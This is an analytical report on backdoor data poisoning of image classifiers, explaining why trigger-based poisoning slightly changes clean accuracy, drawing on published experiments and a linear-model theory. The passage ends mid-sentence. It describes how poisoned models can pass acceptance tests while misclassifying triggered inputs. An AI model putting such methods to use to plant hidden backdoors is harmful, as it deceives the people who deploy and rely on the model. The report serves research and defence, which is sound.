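# Why data-poisoning triggers can change accuracy on clean inputs

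## What poisoning changes, and how clean accuracy is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes. It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of examples, each labeled with a class. Anyone who can tamper with those examples can influence the classifier, and such tampering is called data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides poisoning attacks by aim: an availability attack degrades the classifier on all inputs, a targeted attack changes its prediction on a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

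*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the first backdoor attack. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model, tests it on held-out images, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. The attacker therefore wants the model to give wrong answers when the trigger is present and perform normally otherwise. The wrong answers are usually easy to produce, but accuracy on the customer's test images tends to differ slightly from normal, most often by being a little low. The reason is not obvious, since those images contain no trigger.

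### One case and two measures

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested one of the simplest versions of the attack. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels. To poison 5% of the training set, they picked 400 images at random from the digits 1 to 9, painted a white 3 × 3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed their labels to 0. The square covers 9 of the 784 pixels in an image. Gu and colleagues, who had put their own trigger in the same corner of MNIST digits, confirmed that this corner is always dark in unaltered images, so no ordinary digit carries such a mark by accident.

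Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs (those without the square) that the trained model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from the other nine classes that it assigns to class 0, the target class. Triggered images of 0 are excluded because assigning them to class 0 is correct and so isn't evidence that the trigger worked. With 5% poison, Khan and Abusaqer measured attack success rates between 0.9856 and 1.0000 on MNIST. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model still assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy and attack success rate can sum to less than one, because the model may also classify a triggered 7 as a 9, which counts towards neither.

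The effect to be explained is the clean accuracy of a model trained on the untouched set minus that of a model trained on the poisoned set. Chance variation in training either model affects this difference.

Clean accuracy is also an average over classes, so it can hide larger changes in individual classes. Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign detector on stop signs that carried a small picture of a bomb and the label "speed limit". Average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on clean warning signs rose by 0.4 percentage points.

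All of these are cases of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the triggered examples. In clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct. NIST gives malware detection as a setting where this is realistic: an attacker can submit files to the platforms that collect them, but antivirus tools supply the labels. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work. (The word "clean" does double duty here. A clean-label example can carry a trigger, and a clean input never does.)

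The poison rate, ε, is the share of the whole training set that the attacker poisons. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the rate as a share of the target class, and the two figures can differ by a factor of five or more. In its experiments on flower photographs, a rate of "10%" with daisies as the target meant 71 poisoned images, or 1.8% of the set.

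### Four changes in one edit

Painting squares on 400 digits and relabelling them makes some labels wrong, adds a pattern that the data did not contain before, and removes some clean examples from their class. Because the data is different, training also takes a different path and produces a different model. Each of these four changes can change clean accuracy by itself.

Wrong labels reduce clean accuracy even when nobody adds a trigger. Khan and Abusaqer also tested plain label flipping, in which they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label but didn't alter the images. On MNIST, flipping 5% of the labels lowered the clean accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 2.4 percentage points, and flipping 20% lowered it by 7.05. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points at any flipping rate. The effect of a given number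 of wrong labels therefore depends heavily on the model.

Learning the trigger changes which features a neural network detects. Gu and colleagues found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of their MNIST network. In their road-sign network, they found groups of neurons near the end of the image-processing layers that seemed to fire only when the trigger was present. They strengthened those neurons by multiplying their incoming weights by a factor k, then retrained the last layers on clean Swedish road signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Clean accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% at k = 1, 71.3% at k = 10 and 59.4% at k = 100, although the training examples and labels were the same each time. If the neurons had responded only to the trigger, strengthening them would not have affected clean images, so the trigger detector must overlap somewhat with the parts of the network that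 recognize ordinary signs. However, poisoning alone does not increase weights a hundredfold, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a normal drop in clean accuracy comes from this overlap.

Whether poisoning removes clean examples from the training set depends on how the triggered images are added. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies and kept every original. Truong and colleagues also kept the originals in their own class, but discarded clean images of the target class to keep all class sizes constant. Khan and Abusaqer altered images in place, which removed the clean originals and also changed the class proportions. In their 5% case, each of the digits 1 to 9 lost about 44 of its roughly 800 examples, and class 0 grew from about 800 to about 1,200. At 20%, the other digits had about 620 examples each, and class 0 made up 30% of the training set.

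A shortage of clean data clearly lowers accuracy. Truong and colleagues' models fell short of published accuracies when trained on about 60% of the available images, but matched them when trained on the full set. It is much less clear how far the smaller shortages in a typical attack matter. Truong and colleagues saw accuracy decline steadily as the poison rate rose and pointed out that the number of real target-class examples was shrinking at the same time. But they plotted that decline on a validation set that contained poisoned images, so it is not strictly a decline in clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues saw the error on clean MNIST digits rise with the share of triggered images, and lost examples cannot explain that rise because they had removed no clean images.

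Very small disturbances are enough to change the path of training. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) cites earlier findings that altering a single bit of a network's initial parameters leads to a very different trained network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, in short trainings, two runs that differed only by a slight change to one initial weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions, compared with about 8.5% for runs with entirely different random choices. Replacing 5% of the training set is a much larger change than altering one weight. A network trained on poisoned data will therefore differ from its clean counterpart on many individual images even if the poison has no systematic effect, and its accuracy may be slightly higher or lower by chance.

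### Seeds and the spread between runs

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed gives the same random draws. What a seed controls varies from one experiment to another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which deals with small trainable add-ons to language models, a single seed fixes which examples to poison, the initial weights and the order of the training data. For neural networks, using the same seed for a clean and a poisoned run mostly fails to cancel out the effects of chance, because the two runs diverge as soon as their data differ.

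The usual remedy is to repeat the training with several seeds. Suppose someone trains five models on clean data and gets clean accuracies of 93.5, 93.9, 93.6, 94.1 and 93.4% (the figures are invented). The mean is 93.7. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one run from the mean, is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}\approx 0.29$$

percentage points, where $a_i$ is the accuracy of run $i$, $\bar a$ the mean and $n$ the number of runs. The standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{n}\approx 0.13$, and it indicates how far a five-run mean is likely to stray from the mean of endlessly many runs. Now five models trained on poisoned data give 93.2, 93.6, 93.1, 93.7 and 93.4%. Their mean is 93.4, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.11.

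The drop is 0.3 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.13^2+0.11^2}\approx 0.17$. That is less than two standard errors, and with so few runs the 95% interval extends from a rise of 0.1 to a drop of 0.7. Training only one model of each kind could have shown anything from a loss of 1.0 (from 94.1 to 93.1) to a gain of 0.3 (from 93.4 to 93.7). Twenty runs of each with the same spread would reduce the standard error to 0.09, and a drop of 0.3 would then be hard to attribute to chance.

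Changing only the random seed can shift clean accuracy by half a percentage point. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports 500 training runs of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes. Results near 90.5% were as common as results near 91.0%. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports retraining backdoored models for four attacks on CIFAR-10, with four additional seeds per attack and a 5% poisoning rate. For three of the four attacks, clean accuracy varied by less than 0.5 percentage points.

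Fixing only some of the random choices in training also does little to reduce the variation in accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* tested three of these choices, the initial weights, the data order and the random image alterations, with 4,000 runs for each condition. After one pass over the data, the standard deviation in test accuracy was 1.33% when all three varied, and letting only one vary reduced the variance by 25 to 40%. After 64 passes, varying any one of them produced as much variance as varying all three.

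Poisoning adds another source of randomness, the choice of which images to poison. Wu and colleagues note that most attacks choose them at random and that the attack's performance often fluctuates widely between repetitions. They are describing attack success, and I know of no reason to expect equally large swings in clean accuracy. Still, runs that use the same seed for this choice poison the same images, so they don't show the variation it causes. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found noticeable variability between repeated runs and recommends routinely repeating runs and reporting means and standard deviations.

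A finite test set adds uncertainty that running more seeds doesn't remove. A model with a true accuracy $p$, tested on $m$ images, has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which is about 0.7 percentage points for 90% accuracy and 2,000 images. Smaller test sets have larger standard errors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* includes a one-seed sweep over 0, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 poisoned examples, with clean accuracies of 0.957, 0.966, 0.974, 0.966, 0.957 and 0.948. These values move in steps of about 0.009, which would be the effect of one example in a test set of about 115. The apparent rise and fall in accuracy as poisoning increases is therefore probably a difference of only three test examples.

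### How large the effect is

The first reported changes in clean accuracy were small. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 possible attacks that make a model misclassify one MNIST digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell by up to 0.05 points.

In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) report the broadest set of measurements, from 11,120 backdoored models and 60 clean ones. They used four well-known image networks and the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. For the main attack they varied the size, position and colour of a square trigger, set the poison rate at 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%, and repeated every setting five times. Poisoned images replaced their clean originals, so the number of training examples stayed the same.

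Clean accuracy fell in almost all cases, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points at the highest poison rate. The loss stayed below 1 point except for the 152-layer ResNet on TinyImageNet, whose mean accuracy fell from 83.96% without poison to 82.90, 82.45, 82.09 and 81.90% as the rate rose. Half of that loss of about 2 points had already occurred at a poison rate of 0.5%, so the damage is not simply proportional to the number of poisoned images. The drop also grew with the poison rate in most of the other combinations, though less evenly.

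The ResNet drop of 2.06 points is well outside the noise. If the reported ± values are standard deviations, its five clean runs had a spread of 0.19 points, which gives the clean mean a standard error of about 0.09. GoogLeNet on TinyImageNet lost 0.05 points at the lowest poison rate, but the standard error of its clean mean alone is about 0.08, so that single result is inconclusive. VGG's accuracy on MNIST rose slightly, but its five clean runs had a spread of 1.17 points around a mean of 99.09%, which suggests that one bad run lowered the baseline. I think small losses are real in general because so many of the small changes are losses, and they grow with the poison rate.

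Abad and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy falls more with strong models and large datasets. I'm not convinced, because ResNet was also the most accurate network on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.32 points there, while AlexNet, the least accurate, lost 0.77.

The poisoned averages pool triggers of many sizes, positions and colours, so their spread combines differences between triggers with differences between runs. A higher poison rate means more wrong labels, more triggers and fewer clean images, and it is impossible to tell from the averages which of these did the damage. Abad and colleagues started with networks already trained on a large photograph collection and froze nearly all the layers. For three of the four networks, this is close to fixed-feature training, where only a read-out on a frozen representation adapts to the new data. The experiments therefore reveal little about how poison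 affects a network that is still forming its internal representation. The fourth network, AlexNet, resisted the backdoor until Abad and colleagues unfroze a few more layers. On TinyImageNet, unfreezing those layers lowered clean accuracy from about 46% to 21.73%, and the poison lowered it by only another 0.84 points.

Khan and Abusaqer's poison rates start where those of Abad and colleagues end, and their models are much simpler. They used logistic regression, a random forest and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which, like logistic regression, separates classes with flat boundaries. They tested these on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy were lost at poison rates of 5, 10 and 20%, with a minus sign where accuracy rose.

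| Dataset and model | Label flipping: 5 / 10 / 20% | Trigger and relabelling: 5 / 10 / 20% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 |
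| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 |

With the trigger, clean accuracy on MNIST never changed by more than 1.15 percentage points. The largest loss on either dataset was 3.30 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST at 20% poison. All these figures come from one fixed seed, 42, so the variation between runs is unknown. One test image out of 2,000 changes accuracy by 0.05 points, so two of the three rises in the table each reflect a single extra correct answer. On both datasets, the SVM also lost less accuracy at 10% poison than at 5%, a reversal one would expect if changes of about half a point were mostly chance.

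I suspect the loss of 3.30 points, or 66 images, is real. If the clean and poisoned SVMs made their mistakes on unrelated images, the standard error from the test set would be about 1.4 points. Their mistakes surely overlap, so the actual error is smaller. But this is the largest loss in 18 comparisons, and with a single seed we can't rule out an unlucky choice of which 1,600 images to poison.

The single seed can hardly explain the gap between the two columns for the linear models. At 20% poisoning, logistic regression on MNIST was trained with 1,600 wrong labels in both cases. Its clean accuracy fell by 7.05 points when the mislabeled images were plain and by 0.25 points when they carried a white square. The attacks also differed in how they assigned the wrong labels, though, since label flipping spread them over all the classes and the backdoor set them all to class 0.

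## Wrong labels, and why a stronger trigger can reduce their harm

Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression lost far less clean accuracy to wrong labels when the mislabelled images also carried a trigger. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, give a mathematical account that would predict such a gap. They keep the number of wrong labels fixed, work out how clean accuracy changes as the trigger gets stronger, and conclude that a strong trigger undoes much of the damage the wrong labels would do alone.

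### The model

Each input is a list of $p$ numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. Inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ for class +1 and $-\mu$ for class −1. Both classes have the same covariance matrix $C$, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The attacker chooses inputs from class −1 that make up a fraction ε of the whole training set, adds $\alpha v$ to each one, and changes its label to +1. The trigger direction $v$ has length 1, so α alone sets the trigger strength.

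The classifier is linear. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $w^\top x$, and predicts class +1 if the score is positive. Training on $n$ examples finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i\,w^\top x_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The label $y_i$ is +1 or −1, so $y_i\,w^\top x_i$ is positive when the classifier gets example $i$ right. The loss $L(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives logistic regression, and the squared loss $L(t)=\tfrac12(1-t)^2$ gives ridge regression. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights.

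Two assumptions matter greatly. The first is that $p$ and $n$ are of similar size, with a fixed ratio κ = $p/n$, whereas classical statistics lets $n$ grow far beyond $p$. The second is that the trigger direction is perpendicular to the class direction μ and stays perpendicular after any stretching by $C$. Flynn and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and that nobody designs a corner patch to resemble the difference between two classes.

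The model also has no adjustable threshold, so its boundary always passes through the midpoint between the two class averages. Relabelling 5% of a balanced training set changes the class proportions from 50:50 to 45:55, which might make an ordinary classifier predict class +1 more often, but the theory leaves out this effect.

### Two ways to fit a mislabelled example

At α = 0, poisoning is plain label noise, because a poisoned example is an ordinary member of class −1 with the label +1. Its average value of $y\,w^\top x$ is $-w^\top\mu$, which is negative for any useful classifier. Apart from fitting the random details of individual examples, training can reduce the loss on poisoned examples only by making $w^\top\mu$ smaller. But $w^\top\mu$ also separates the clean classes, so every clean example gets a weaker score.

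With a trigger, the average score becomes $\alpha\,w^\top v-w^\top\mu$, so weight along $v$ can offset the wrong label. If $w^\top\mu$ is 0.5, the average score is positive when the weight along $v$ exceeds 0.1 at α = 5, or 0.025 at α = 20. Once the score is well above zero, the logistic loss is nearly flat and the example has little further influence on the weights, so $w^\top\mu$ can stay large. With a weak trigger of α = 0.1, the weight along $v$ would have to exceed 5, which the regularisation penalises heavily. Such a weight would also add noise to the score of every clean input.

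For losses that fall to zero as the score grows, such as the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that a strong enough trigger entirely removes the influence of the wrong labels if $n$ is far larger than $p$. They take the weights that are best for the clean examples alone and add a weight of $\alpha^{-1/2}$ along $v$. As $\alpha$ grows, the average score of a poisoned example grows like $\sqrt\alpha$, so its loss tends to zero, and so does the added weight. The total loss therefore approaches the lowest value achievable on the clean examples alone. Because the regularised loss has a single minimum, the trained weights must approach the weights fitted to those examples.

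### Alignment with the class and with the trigger

The quantity $w^\top\mu$, averaged over random training sets, is the benign alignment, $h_\mu$. The corresponding average of $w^\top v$ is the trigger alignment, $h_v$. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues derive both in closed form. Their formulas are easier to read with two abbreviations, $a=\tau g_{\mu\mu}$ and $b=\tau g_{vv}$, where

$$g_{\mu\mu}=\mu^\top(\lambda I+\tau C)^{-1}\mu,\qquad g_{vv}=v^\top(\lambda I+\tau C)^{-1}v .$$

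The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and corrects for the limited amount of data. Without regularisation it equals $1-p/n$. Roughly, $a$ measures how well separated the classes are relative to their scatter, and $b$ measures how cheaply the classifier can use the trigger direction. Neither depends on α or ε. The alignments are then, up to errors that vanish as $p$ and $n$ grow,

$$h_\mu(\alpha)=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,ab\,\alpha^2}{1+a+\varepsilon b\,(1+(1-\varepsilon)a)\,\alpha^2},$$

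$$h_v(\alpha)=\frac{\varepsilon b\,(1+2(1-\varepsilon)a)\,\alpha}{1+a+\varepsilon b\,(1+(1-\varepsilon)a)\,\alpha^2}.$$

Without poison, the benign alignment is $a/(1+a)$. At α = 0, the wrong labels multiply this by $1-2\varepsilon$, because each mislabeled example loses its own correct contribution and cancels that of one correct example. As α increases, $h_\mu$ rises steadily towards $(1-\varepsilon)a/(1+(1-\varepsilon)a)$, which is closer to the unpoisoned value but always below it. Raising the poison rate lowers $h_\mu$ at every trigger strength.

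The trigger alignment rises and then falls, since its numerator grows with α and its denominator with α². The peak is at

$$\alpha_\star^2=\frac{1+a}{\varepsilon b\,(1+(1-\varepsilon)a)} .$$

Beyond this point the trigger is strong enough that a smaller weight can detect it. Both formulas contain α² multiplied by $b$, so a trigger in a direction where the data vary little (where $b$ is large) behaves like a stronger trigger. At any fixed strength, the direction in which the data vary least gives the largest trigger alignment.

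*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) contains the same rise and fall but does not discuss it. The paper analyses ridge regression on Gaussian inputs that carry no information about their labels. An unpoisoned classifier scores 50% on such data, so clean accuracy cannot fall. Without regularisation, the trigger alignment is $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1+\alpha^2\varepsilon)$, which rises until $\alpha=1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and then falls. The paper tests with a trigger of the same strength as in training, and the average score, $\alpha$ times the alignment, keeps growing as $\alpha$ increases.

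The factor of 2 in that expression appears to be a mistake. The derivation drops a term by assuming that the original labels balance out, but the poisoned examples all came from class −1. With the factor, the average score of a triggered input would approach 2 for very strong triggers, even though the regression is fitting a label of 1. Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ in the later formula gives $\alpha\varepsilon/(1+\alpha^2\varepsilon)$, which has no factor of 2. The peak is in the same place with or without the factor.

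### The noise floor

A clean input from class +1 has a Gaussian score with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top Cw$. The classifier is right when the score is positive, and by symmetry the other class gives the same result, so

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top C\,w}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If μ and $v$ are both directions along which $C$ merely stretches, with variances $s_\mu^2$ and $s_v^2$, the variance of the score splits into

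$$\sigma^2=\frac{s_\mu^2}{\|\mu\|^2}\,h_\mu^2+s_v^2\,h_v^2+\zeta .$$

These terms come from the scatter of clean inputs along the class direction, their scatter along the trigger direction, and weights in all other directions that training has fitted to chance patterns in the training sample. The last term, ζ, is the noise floor. Each of the $p$ directions adds a small amount that shrinks as $1/n$, so the floor is proportional to $p/n$.

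Without the noise floor, wrong labels alone do not reduce accuracy in this model. If ζ and the trigger term are both zero, accuracy equals $\Phi(\|\mu\|/s_\mu)$ whatever the value of $h_\mu$. Wrong labels only shorten the weight vector, which scales down every score without changing its sign. There is therefore no harm for a strong trigger to reduce. With a noise floor, wrong labels do lower accuracy, because they shrink the useful part of the weights but not the random part.

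El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, found the same pattern for label noise without a trigger. In their ridge classifier, a total share ε of wrong labels multiplies the average score by $1-2\varepsilon$ but does not affect one part of the noise, which is tied to $p/n$ and vanishes when $n$ is much larger than $p$. They also analysed a corrected loss, designed to cancel the bias from wrong labels, which restores the average score to what correct labels would give. However, this loss amplifies the noise, and its accuracy can be poor in high dimensions. So a larger benign alignment improves accuracy only if the noise does not grow with it.

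### A worked example

Take ε = 0.05 and $a=b=1$, with a class mean of length 1, a variance of 1 along both μ and $v$, and a noise floor fixed at 0.1. (The arithmetic in this example is this report's own, based on the formulas above.) In these units α = 5 means a shift of five standard deviations along the trigger direction. At α = 5,

$$h_\mu=\frac{0.9+0.0475\times25}{2+0.0975\times25}\approx0.470,\qquad h_v=\frac{0.145\times5}{2+0.0975\times25}\approx0.163,$$

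and clean accuracy is $\Phi\big(0.470/\sqrt{0.221+0.027+0.1}\big)\approx\Phi(0.797)$, or 78.7%. The table gives the same calculation for other strengths, followed by two variations on the noise floor.

| | α = 0 | α = 5 | α = 20 | α → ∞ | No poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign alignment $h_\mu$ | 0.450 | 0.470 | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.500 |
| Trigger alignment $h_v$ | 0 | 0.163 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
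| Clean accuracy, ζ = 0.1 | 79.3% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Clean accuracy, ζ = 0 | 84.1% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Clean accuracy, ζ recalculated | 78.6% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% |

With the noise floor at 0.1, wrong labels alone lower accuracy by 0.8 points, and a very strong trigger recovers most of that. As the trigger gets stronger, accuracy first falls to about 78.7% around α = 4, near the peak of the trigger alignment, and returns to its starting level only at about α = 10. Benign alignment rises throughout, so the dip comes from the trigger's own variance term. Clean inputs also vary along $v$, and this variation adds noise to their scores once the classifier puts weight on $v$. Without a noise floor, the trigger can only lower accuracy, which at best returns to its starting level.

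The effects on accuracy are larger at higher poison rates. With ε = 0.2 and everything else unchanged, wrong labels alone reduce accuracy to 75.4%, and adding a very strong trigger raises it to 79.2%.

Holding the noise floor fixed is a simplification. The floor contains a factor γ, the average squared slope of the loss over the training examples, which is large when many examples fit badly. The last row of the table uses a floor recalculated for a case where the theory gives a simple answer, with no regularisation and a variance of 1 in every direction. In that case, a floor of 0.1 for the unpoisoned model corresponds to $p/n=1/6$. Plain wrong labels raise the floor to 0.119, and a very strong trigger lowers it to 0.097. Wrong labels therefore do more harm than the fixed-floor calculation shows, and a strong trigger recovers more. Accuracy still dips, to about 78.3% near α = 3, but the dip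 is shallower and ends before α = 6.

The limit of 0.487 is slightly below the benign alignment of 0.5 that training on the remaining clean examples alone would give in this example. The difference arises because the squared loss penalises scores above 1 as well as below it, so the random scatter of the poisoned examples still influences training even when the trigger is very strong. The logistic loss doesn't have this problem, because it approaches zero for high scores.

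Training with a stronger trigger helps the attacker only if the test trigger is also stronger. Suppose the test trigger's strength is fixed at 5, perhaps because the attacker can put only a small sticker on a sign. In the example with the fixed floor, raising the training strength from 5 to 20 then reduces the attack success rate from 72% to 41%, while clean accuracy rises by about one point. If the test strength is also raised to 20, the attack success rate is 94%.

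### Whether accuracy rises steadily

Flynn and colleagues list the claim that clean accuracy increases with trigger strength among their proven results for the squared loss, but their proof covers only benign alignment. To extend it to accuracy, they neglect the trigger's variance term as small. In an appendix, they fold that term into an "effective noise" and then differentiate as though the noise did not depend on α. The worked example shows that this step can fail. The proof for the logistic loss is weaker still. It establishes the limit for very strong triggers and shows that a single gradient descent step away from the clean-only weights lowers benign alignment at any trigger strength, but it does not establish that alignment rises steadily with trigger strength.

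With a fixed noise floor, the exact condition for a triggered attack to leave clean accuracy higher than plain wrong labels do is

$$s_v^2\,h_v(\alpha)^2<\zeta\left[\left(\frac{h_\mu(\alpha)}{h_\mu(0)}\right)^2-1\right].$$

At α = 5 in the example, the left side is 0.027 and the right side is 0.009, so accuracy is lower. At α = 20, the inequality reverses, with 0.005 on the left and 0.016 on the right. For very weak triggers, the comparison depends on whether ζ exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.65 in the example. The claim of a steady rise is therefore safest where the noise floor is large or where clean data vary little along the trigger.

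Flynn and colleagues estimated the size of each term for real images by numerically solving the equations for logistic regression, using the class averages and covariance of two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles. The class signal accounted for 79.9% of the score variance, the noise floor for 19.7%, and the trigger for 0.46%, while a cross term between class and trigger subtracted 0.05%. With those proportions, the benign alignment needs to rise by only about 1.2% to outweigh the trigger term. Whatever the classifier's accuracy, a variance share of 0.46% can lower it by at most about 0.06 percentage points, or between one and two images in a test set of 2,400, which is too small to notice in practice.

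However, these percentages are for only one trigger strength, which the paper does not state. The trigger's share is zero at α = 0 and shrinks again for strong triggers, so one value can't show that it is negligible at every strength. The paper also gives two poison rates, 0.05 in the table's caption and 0.1 in the appendix, perhaps because 5% of the whole set is 10% of the airplanes. The trigger term's absolute value, 0.003, would be 0.05% of the total rather than the reported 0.46%. Either share is small, so the conclusion still holds for that one trigger strength.

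### Tests on images

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 9,600 training and 2,400 test images of airplanes and automobiles. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so $p/n$ is about 0.32. Flynn and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, or about 480 airplanes, by adding a 2 × 2-pixel patch in the top-left corner and relabelling them as automobiles. They tried 20 strengths from 0 to 1.5 for the training trigger and always used 0.5 for the test trigger. The patch covers 12 numbers (four pixels in three colours), so a strength of 1.5 adds about 0.43 to each of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

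They trained logistic regression 25 times at each strength. Clean accuracy rose with α across the whole range, while the attack success rate peaked and then fell. They repeated the experiment on artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance as the photographs and got closely matching results, although photographs are not Gaussian. This is consistent with earlier work, cited by El Firdoussi and Seddik, showing that the accuracy of such classifiers in high dimensions depends only on the means and covariances of the data. The theoretical curves come from solving the full equations numerically, so they are better evidence for a steady rise on this dataset than the argument that neglects the trigger term.

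The same trends, including higher clean accuracy with stronger triggers, appeared in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network to which none of the proofs apply. Flynn and colleagues trained it for 50 passes over the data, using the same two classes and 5% poison. They again did 25 runs per setting, each with a different split into training and test images. They plot the accuracies as curves with one-standard-deviation bands but give no table of values, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

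In both experiments the curve begins at α = 0, where the training set already contains the wrong labels. A rise along the curve means that a strong trigger does less damage than a weak one, not that poisoning improves the network.

The ResNet result is consistent with the linear model's explanation but doesn't confirm the mechanism. The variance calculation covers only logistic regression, and nobody has measured this kind of noise floor in the network. A deep network can also learn a detector for the trigger instead of only assigning weight to existing pixels. A separate theory of quadratic neurons addresses that possibility.

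Granziol and Flynn provide some further measurements, which vary the poison rate rather than the trigger strength. On MNIST, they put a small cross in the corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0, about 9% of the whole set, and relabelled them as 0. The clean accuracy of a linear classifier went from 88.24% to 87.75%. They also trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates (the size of each training step), with these clean accuracies:

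| Poisoned fraction | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.01 | 84.85 | 84.55 | 84.09 | 84.32 | 84.22 | 82.08 |
| Learning rate 0.03 | 88.90 | 89.04 | 89.38 | 88.99 | 88.65 | 86.68 |

Accuracy stays within about 0.8 points of its value at a poisoned fraction of 0.1% until the fraction exceeds 10%, and changing the seed alone can move CIFAR-10 accuracy by half a point. The drop of more than 2 points at 30% is harder to attribute to chance. If the trigger shields the network from the wrong labels, we would expect such small losses even with so many of them. But the comparison doesn't include networks trained on the same wrong labels without a trigger, so the small losses could also be due to ordinary tolerance of label noise.

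Khan and Abusaqer's white square on MNIST is an especially favourable case for the theory. Clean digits are always dark in that corner, so they do not vary along the trigger direction and the trigger's variance term is zero. The square is also as bright as it can be. The formulas then predict no dip and almost complete recovery, consistent with the small loss that logistic regression showed. This is only rough support, because MNIST has ten classes, the wrong labels were distributed differently in the two attacks, and results at a single trigger strength can't show how the damage changes with strength.

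### The ceiling on recovery

Flynn and colleagues describe benign alignment as rising "to its unpoisoned value", but in their proof for losses such as the logistic, the limit is a model fitted to the clean examples that remain after poisoning. If the attacker altered 5% of the images in place, this is the same as deleting those images and training on the other 95%. The regularisation also has slightly more effect, because there are fewer examples to offset it. Having less useful data can therefore cause a small loss of accuracy even when the wrong labels no longer have any influence.

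The maximum accuracy is higher if the attacker adds triggered copies and keeps the originals, as Gu and colleagues did with MNIST. The clean examples are then the full original training set, so a sufficiently strong trigger should restore the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. Gu and colleagues still saw small increases in clean error. The trigger's variance term can't explain these increases, since their trigger was in the same dark corner. However, their neural network learned its own image filters, and the linear theory does not cover changes to those filters.

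This account gives no reason to expect a poisoned model to have higher clean accuracy than an unpoisoned one. The trigger gives the model an easy way to fit wrong labels, which can prevent harm those labels would otherwise cause, but it carries no information about how to tell airplanes from automobiles. If a poisoned model outperforms one trained on the untouched data by more than the variation between runs, the improvement must come from something other than recovery from label noise.

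## Distance from the clean data and spare capacity

The linear theory covers one kind of classifier. Distance helps explain small losses of clean accuracy more generally. If the trigger moves the poisoned examples far enough from all clean inputs, a model can fit them without changing its predictions on clean inputs.

### A weighted average of nearby labels

The effect of distance is easiest to calculate for a kernel smoother, a classifier that stores the training examples and averages their labels, giving nearby examples more weight. With labels 1 and 0, its estimate of the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class 1 is

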